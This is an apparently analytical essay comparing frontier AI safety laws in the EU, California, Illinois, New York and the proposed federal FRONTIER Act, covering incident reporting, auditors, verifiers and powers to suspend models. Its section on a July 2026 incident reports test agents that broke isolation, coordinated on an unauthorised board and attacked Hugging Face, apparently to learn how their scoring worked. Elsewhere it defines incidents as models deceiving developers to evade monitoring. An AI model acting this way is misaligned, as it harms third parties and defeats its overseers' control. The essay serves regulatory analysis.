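If the law sets a minimum standard, a developer that falls below it breaks the law whatever its own safety framework says. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can find a framework too weak even if the developer has followed it fully. But the article is general and the code of practice lets developers define their own risk tiers, so the Commission would have to show that a developer's choice was unreasonable. New York's Department of Financial Services could probably set a minimum under its rulemaking power,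 though the legislature did not tell it to.

The FRONTIER Act does give such an instruction, and the Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements every year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each framework must conform to these requirements. However, section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which sets out the duty to have a framework and the fine for breaching that duty, does not mention them. A developer could therefore argue that a framework covering the nine subjects satisfies section 4 even if it falls short of the minimum requirements. A court would probably disagree, since the requirements would otherwise have no purpose, but a cross-reference in section 4 would prevent the argument.

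The bill only tells the Under Secretary to address each subject on the list, so rules that required a chapter on cybersecurity without saying how good the cybersecurity must be would comply and change little. But a regulator that set a numerical limit today on how much a model may help with nerve agents would be guessing, because tests of such help are new and experts dispute what they measure. A workable minimum for the first few years would require every developer to state a measurable limit for each listed risk, name the test it will use and give notice before relaxing the limit. The rival's promise to weigh expert advice would not meet that minimum, and Brandt would not be at a disadvantage for having been precise.

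### Securing model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on other computers and remove its safeguards. All the American texts make the security of unreleased weights a topic for the framework, but none sets a standard of protection. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Under the code, a developer must say which attackers it intends to withstand, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing.

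A standard for a stricter rule already exists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes 38 ways of attacking a developer and defines five levels of security. The highest level should withstand attacks by the most capable state agencies. A regulator could require a given level for models that cross a danger threshold. Reaching the highest level would take years and slow a company's research, so requiring it immediately would amount to a ban on training. A lower level, enough to stop criminals and most insiders, is a more realistic starting point.

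### Reports on new models

A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In the three states, a small developer's report lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to report the risk assessments it carried out under a framework, but only large developers need a framework. Quill, the hypothetical laboratory with rich investors and no revenue, would therefore have none to report.

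In the EU, the developer must send the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describes its tests. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too. To allow for frequent releases, the code lets the developer skip the outside evaluators if a new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed fully. The developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

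The states' rules against false statements are broader than the House bill's. In California and Illinois, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whether in a report, an interview or an advertisement, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The FRONTIER Act covers only particular documents. It forbids knowingly false statements in the report on a new model, and it sets fines for false information in a large developer's registration and for material misrepresentations in the report that a very large developer files after an IVO's assessment.

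Release reports don't cover models that a company uses only internally. California and Illinois therefore require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers in California can choose a different reasonable schedule themselves, while under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would have to agree to it. The California duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that does no assessments doesn't have to send anything, unless its framework commits it to regular assessments.

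### Incident reports

California counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

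Illinois uses the same definition. New York's also makes injury or death a condition for reporting theft and loss of control, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. If a spy copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, none of the three states would require a report until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act removes this condition, so theft or loss of control is reportable even if no one is hurt.

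New York's legislators narrowed the definition when they amended the RAISE Act. According to National Law Review, the original definition covered the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a frontier model and any critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has 72 hours from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a similar rule that starts the 72 hours at either a reasonable belief or a firm determination. All four texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

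Under the EU's code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates while the incident lasts and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

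Incident reports in the US can be very short. Illinois and California require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require more by rule, but its section on incident reports includes no power to demand documents or question staff afterwards. For the very largest developers, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment by an IVO. Investigation powers are stronger in aviation, where the US safety board that investigates crashes can compel evidence.

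Officials in California and Illinois may share the reports with other agencies but not with the public, who will see only a yearly summary without names. Readers will often be able to guess which companies it describes because there are so few in the field.

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an institute that tests AI systems, published a separate investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them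 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

California's was the only American frontier law in force at the time. No one is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the law's reporting triggers for theft and loss of control, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The only remaining trigger is deception. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls by communicating when they should have been isolated, and the exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI would also have to conclude that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against it, which may or may not include setting up an unauthorised message board, and that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A cautious lawyer would advise reporting the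 episode, though a less cautious one could defend not reporting it.

The FRONTIER Act would have made a report much harder to avoid, since it requires one whenever a developer loses control of a model, and the agents had attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time. That argument is weak, since the company took a week to identify what the agents had done, but a definition would rule it out. The definition could cover any model that acts outside the environment to which its developer has confined it.

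In the EU, the code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event best, and OpenAI had signed the code. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the event. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm of a listed kind, such as serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so whether the event qualified depends on what data the agents reached. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet offered in Europe, it could also have argued that the duty to report had not begun. The Commission had no power to enforce that duty until August.

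The deadlines in the table assume that OpenAI first had a reasonable belief on 20 July.

| Law | Reportable? | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, if the model was on the EU market | 25 July | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Arguable, as deception only | 4 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | Arguable, as deception only | 23 July | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
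| Illinois SB 315, had it been in force | Arguable, as deception only | 23 July | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, had it been in force | Very probably, as loss of control | 23 July | Under Secretary |

Even the earliest American reporting deadline falls ten days after the attack ended and a week after Hugging Face had told the public. These deadlines all depend on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report late without breaking the rule. Hugging Face, the victim, knew sooner and could have reported the attack on 16 July through one of the public channels that California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act provide. But officials must review reports only from developers, and "may" review reports from anyone else. If they also had to review any report from a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked, the government would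 have learned of this attack four days before OpenAI did.

### Protecting staff who raise concerns

Where a law provides no outside check, employees are the most likely source of information about a breach. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

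If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can award legal fees and order temporary relief during the case. Illinois copied the ban, the notices and the internal channel, and added its emergency management agency to the list of authorities. It left out the rules on proof and fees, so employees there must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act for remedies.

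The main weakness is that the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across falsified test results is not covered. General law in both states still protects employees who report a breach of the law, so the gap mostly affects those who report dangers that don't involve a breach. Such dangers may be common in a new field with few rules.

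New York's original text banned retaliation against employees who disclosed a risk of critical harm. The final act, as the New York State Senate published it, has no section on retaliation. New York employees still have some protection, because the state's general labour law covers workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff, and the AI Office has its own channel for tips. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft, so nothing in the bill would stop a company from dismissing an engineer who used its confidential channel to tell the Under Secretary about a loss of control. Restoring the June text would be the easiest improvement to the bill,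 because the bill already includes the reporting channel.

### Verification under section 5, step by step

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act addresses this problem in more detail than any of the other texts, but it applies only to very large developers.

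An organisation that wants a licence to operate as an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the tests and methods it will use, how it will prescribe corrections and check that they are made, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision. The developer then chooses and hires a licensed IVO.

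The IVO can ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit in its report. The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report starts a timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
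| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. |
| By 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about each recommended correction. |
| Within 7 days of that answer | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough. |
| By 30 | The developer files its framework, the key findings and the opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report. |

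The IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot bargain over the wording before the government sees it. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report, and the developer must file its response within 21 days of receiving that report. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then consider an emergency order.

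An IVO does not approve releases. A developer that releases a model every four weeks would release about six between regular reports, and the IVO would catch a problem in the third before the next report only through its continuing monitoring. Section 5 also does not clearly require the developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends. The developer must say what it intends to do, and it faces fines for failing to answer or for materially misrepresenting its plans, but it could truthfully answer that it intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary's rules must deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might be enough to make corrections mandatory. If not, a developer could decline to act on every recommendation as long as the danger was not imminent.

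The IVO's standard is also unusual. A model passes if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that a model will help cause an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year. If the developer can show that the model's medical uses will probably save 500 a year, the model passes, though many people would find that chance of such a disaster intolerable. The IVO must also forecast the benefits, relying mainly on information from the company selling the model. A limit on the risk alone would be easier to check and probably closer to what the public expects from a safety law.

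### The audits in Illinois and California

Illinois requires a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first in any state. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act copies most of this clause for its yearly compliance audit of large developers. For the largest developers, this audit is in addition to the IVO's work.

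The Illinois auditor checks the developer's framework, its model reports, its summaries on internal use and the truth of its statements, while the federal auditor would check only compliance with the framework. An Illinois developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and the state receives only a redacted report. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law's audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent.

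In September 2026, California adopted laws on AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct, while SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. Neither bill, in that form, required frontier developers to hire an auditor or certifier. California has therefore begun to build a system for approving auditors, which Illinois lacks, but unlike Illinois it does not require developers to hire one.

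*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion in early December at which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his colleagues were also considering compulsory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said legislators first had to define what an audit would measure. His point applies to the FRONTIER Act, because each applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own tests. Unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements are demanding, developers could hire the IVO with the easiest tests.

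### A market with five clients

If about five developers fall into the top tier, they will supply all the regular income that IVOs earn from section 5. With three IVOs in the market, two would have two clients each and the third would have one. An IVO that lost a client after a harsh report would lose half or all of its verification income. The bill requires an IVO to show its independence from the AI industry, but most of the IVO's income would come from that industry.

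Company auditors have given in to much weaker pressure. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was roughly 0.6 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, though the partners who handled Enron depended far more on its fees. Accounting firms then checked one another through peer review, and a rival gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of the collapse.

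Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a public board to inspect and punish auditors, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, made lead partners rotate off a client after five years and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The inspections seem to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed the board's inspections with those whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

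The reform left some problems unsolved. The board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, though it deliberately picks risky ones. Senior staff at KPMG, another of the big firms, obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Competition also shrank, because Andersen's collapse left four firms to audit nearly all large American companies. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over tax shelters, but they settled for $456 million instead of going to trial. Many observers thought they feared reducing the four firms to three. The Under Secretary would face the same difficulty in a smaller market. Revoking one of three IVOs' licences would leave two to take on its clients, so the threat of revocation would be weaker.

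The FRONTIER Act includes some of the Sarbanes-Oxley remedies. The Under Secretary can order a special assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which works like an inspection, and Congress's auditors would report every year on the IVO market and its independence. IVOs also have a reason to be candid, because an IVO must lose its licence if a model it has verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This could encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, but overlong reports are a smaller problem than reports that leave weaknesses out. The ban on payment by result covers only compliance auditors, and the bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. It requires no rotation, and it does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after an unfavourable report.

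A better remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For a random group of the 473 plants studied, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and a smokestack is easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a weapon. But the method suits a market with five clients, because the Under Secretary could collect a fee from each, assign IVOs for fixed terms and rotate them. Companies with more than $5 billion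 in revenue over three years can afford the fee.

### Immunity for verifiers

Investors who lose money can sue a company's auditor, but the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs immunity except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That term comes from the law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. The victim must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand the IVO's documents until the court has had a chance to dismiss the case. Under the bill, an IVO that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules has not committed wilful misconduct.

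The exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but section 5 sets no fine for this. The Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's licence, and prosecutors could use the general law against lying to the federal government.

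IVOs need some protection from liability. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and no insurer would cover a small firm for that when its work relies on a new and uncertain science. Without protection there might be no IVOs, in which case section 5 would never take effect. But immunity removes one of the few pressures that could offset an IVO's dependence on its clients. Congress could instead limit liability, for example by making a negligent IVO liable for up to five times its yearly fee from the developer. An insurer could price that risk, and would probably inspect the IVO's work before agreeing to cover it.

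## The power to halt a model and its review in court

Legislators who create a power to halt a model must decide whether a court examines the evidence before or after the model stops. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce issues the order and a court may review it later. Under the bill Anthropic drafted, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model or take it off the European market, usually after evaluating it.

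| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk on a similar scale, from fewer causes | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
| What can stop | Development, deployment, internal use | Release or use | Availability on the EU market |
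| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before any order | After the decision |

### Anthropic's draft and the EU's power

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge of the federal district court in Washington could suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That list omits chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. Commerce could not act alone, even if its officials were sure of the danger, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could act at all.

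The draft may also reach fewer companies. It builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes that framework as covering only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies to every frontier developer, however small. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

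In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance when its documents leave that unclear. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it may then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine.

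The text requires an evaluation only before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission could therefore, in theory, withdraw a model without evaluating it, though it would struggle to defend that decision in court. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but the Commission can skip this period in urgent cases. The Commission can also accept commitments from the developer and make them binding, which is probably how most disputes will end.

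A withdrawal has no expiry date, and a challenge in the EU's General Court does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension. A developer could therefore wait more than a year for a judgment while its model is off the market. The power covers only the EU market, so the Commission cannot stop a training run and generally cannot act against a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

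### Section 8, day by day

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. Read literally, this definition doesn't require the disaster itself to be imminent, so a model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years arguably qualifies today. A developer would reply that "imminent" then adds nothing, because every model with a catastrophic risk would qualify. Congress could settle the question by defining how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

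The Secretary can order a complete shutdown of the model, bar particular users, uses or channels of access, or suspend the model only while it lacks a specified safeguard. The order must include the conditions for lifting it and, if a repair would remove the danger, a description of the repair. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It also covers fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer cannot escape the order by releasing a near-copy under a new name.

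The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the regulator under the bill, but may overrule that official. If the Secretary has published test methods relevant to the danger, a final order must be based partly on an assessment that uses them. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish them.

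The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The dates below assume that the developer applies for a hearing on the last possible day and that the Secretary uses all the time allowed.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
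| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once. |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four committees of Congress, if the Secretary issued it on day 0 |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 44 | Last safe day for a final order, because the provisional order must still be in force |
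| 45 | The provisional order lapses. |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it. |

The provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes sooner. If a developer applies on day 1, it must receive a decision by day 31, and the provisional order then ends by day 38. The Secretary can't prolong the suspension by delaying the decision, because they can't issue a final order until the hearing is over. If the developer doesn't apply, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11.

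At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the company all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception for classified material, so a Secretary who relied on an intelligence agency's report would have to share it. The company's right to see the evidence is strong, but the Secretary picks any hearing officer and makes the decision, and few officials will rule that their own emergency order was a mistake three weeks after issuing it.

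A final order requires a written finding that the risk exists, and the Secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

### From the Secretary to the judge

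Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it only in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move the case as quickly as possible, but it has no deadline for judgment. A developer that received a final order on day 44 and sued the next day might not have a schedule until day 55, by which time the suspended model may already be obsolete. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

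Suing does not pause the order. American courts usually grant a temporary pause if the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that can't be undone. Section 8 appears to remove that option, because it lets a court pause a final order only if the court "determines" that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the developer would probably win but had not finished examining the case would have to leave the order in place.

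Because this standard of review is deferential, a developer would seldom win by arguing that its own tests were better, but it would have a better chance on questions of law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have interpreted statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A judge would therefore decide whether a danger two years away is "imminent", and that decision may affect the outcome more than any dispute over test results.

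If the Attorney General sues a developer for disobeying a final order, the developer cannot argue in that case that the order was invalid. It has to bring its own challenge.

### Provisional orders that no court reviews

Section 8 states that a provisional order is not final agency action, which courts usually require before they review a federal agency's decision. It also bars courts from reviewing, suspending or blocking the order "before a final order has been issued". If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a developer could lose the use of its model for 45 days without a judge ever considering whether the Secretary had good grounds, unless the developer had a constitutional claim.

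Other parts of the section give the developer some arguments against this reading. Under one clause, any federal action that restricts a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk is unenforceable if it does not follow section 8, and the developer can sue. If the Secretary issued a second provisional order on the same facts as the first, which the section forbids, the developer could sue under that clause. But a court would probably dismiss the case, because the bar on reviewing provisional orders has an exception only for constitutional claims.

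The developer could also disobey a provisional order and defend itself when the government sued. The bill stops developers from contesting a final order at that stage but does not mention provisional orders, which suggests that developers could still contest those. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress prevent defendants from contesting wartime price controls at their criminal trials, partly because they could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court. A developer under a provisional order has no earlier chance to challenge it, so it would have a reasonable defence. But it would be risking $10 million a day, and its managers could go to prison if the defence failed.

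A developer might argue instead that courts can always stop an official who plainly exceeds the law. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), a dispute over bank regulation, because the statute clearly barred the suit and the company could get review later. If a provisional order lapses, the statutory bar would still apply, but the developer would have no later review. Even if a court agreed to hear the case, the order would probably have expired by then, and the developer would have to show that it was likely to face the same kind of order again.

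The exception for constitutional claims preserves only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer that believes the Secretary suspended its model to punish it for criticising the government has a different claim, because the order could violate the First Amendment even if section 8 is valid. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims from court, so a judge would probably read the exception broadly enough to allow this one.

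The reading is therefore right for ordinary claims, such as claims that the evidence was weak or that the Secretary skipped a required step. Congress would hear of every provisional order, but the public might not, since the duty to publish covers only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The Secretary could also issue a new provisional order whenever testers found a materially different flaw, and testers find flaws often. The simplest fix would be to treat the Secretary's decision after the hearing as final. A developer that applied on day 1 could then be in court by day 31 at the latest, whatever the Secretary did next.

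### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already halted two frontier models without a statute of this kind. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, unless the company obtained a licence. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night (Fortune, 2026).

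The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

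Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which under export control law tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the department had often sent such letters to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

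Both grounds have weaknesses. The intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian working in Anthropic's offices. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that, under the export rules themselves, it is hard to say Anthropic has released the technology to a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer, because that user never sees the model's weights or code.

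Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, whose author had the letter's text, found the basis novel and uncertain. That view is more persuasive for an order aimed at all foreign users. The basis would be much stronger for an order that covered only the weights.

In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

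The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give selected American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, access to Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter reported by The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) noted that neither side described the technical changes behind the decision. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the flaw justified the suspension.

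Section 8 would have improved some of this. Commerce would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have demanded the evidence. The government would also have needed to show a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's argument that rival models could do the same would have been relevant, because the bill counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". But the argument might not have been decisive, because the bill's separate exclusion for public information does not cover information that comes only from another foundation model.

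The June suspension lasted 18 days. Under section 8 of the bill, Anthropic would probably have spent all of them under a provisional order that no court could review. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on the 11th day, arguing among other things that the June order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Its prospects were uncertain because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, but it could still ask a judge to rule on the order's legal basis. The bill would not have allowed that so early.

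### Speed against protection from abuse

The case for letting an official halt a model before a court reviews the decision is that computer attacks happen quickly. The attack on Hugging Face in July took three days. If a model is helping someone release a pathogen, a week of legal argument could lead to many deaths, whereas a company can recover from a week of lost sales.

Going to a judge first need not take a week, however. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. In October 2002 President George W. Bush's administration asked a federal judge to reopen the West Coast ports during a labour dispute, under a law that makes the government go to court first, and the judge did so the same day. A closed port is easier to understand than a model's ability to design a virus, so a judge might take longer over AI. But a government with clear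 evidence would probably lose only a day or two.

The bigger difference between the two American designs appears when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the government's testers get a dangerous answer in 3 of 200 attempts, while the developer's testers, using a slightly different method, get none in 500. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model, and a court would uphold the order if the reasoning was sound. Under Anthropic's draft, the same evidence might not convince the judge, in which case the model would stay on sale. Tests of frontier models often give unclear results, so the choice of design will determine the outcome of many cases.

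How much harm a mistake does depends on the danger. If a full suspension cost a developer and its customers $30 million a day, 45 days would cost $1.35 billion, more than the bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage. A small chance of damage at that threshold would not justify a full suspension, but a small chance of an epidemic might. The power to restrict only some users or functions is therefore important, because it lets the Secretary act on weaker evidence at a lower cost.

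The case for involving a judge early rests on the government's record with Anthropic. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, called the designation retaliation for the company's views on safety, though he had also signed a court brief supporting the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This record shows why a developer might not trust a hearing before a member of the president's cabinet, though it doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment.

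Anthropic has an interest in making its products harder to suspend. In its June statement, it also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. OpenAI seems to share the worry. It held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers".

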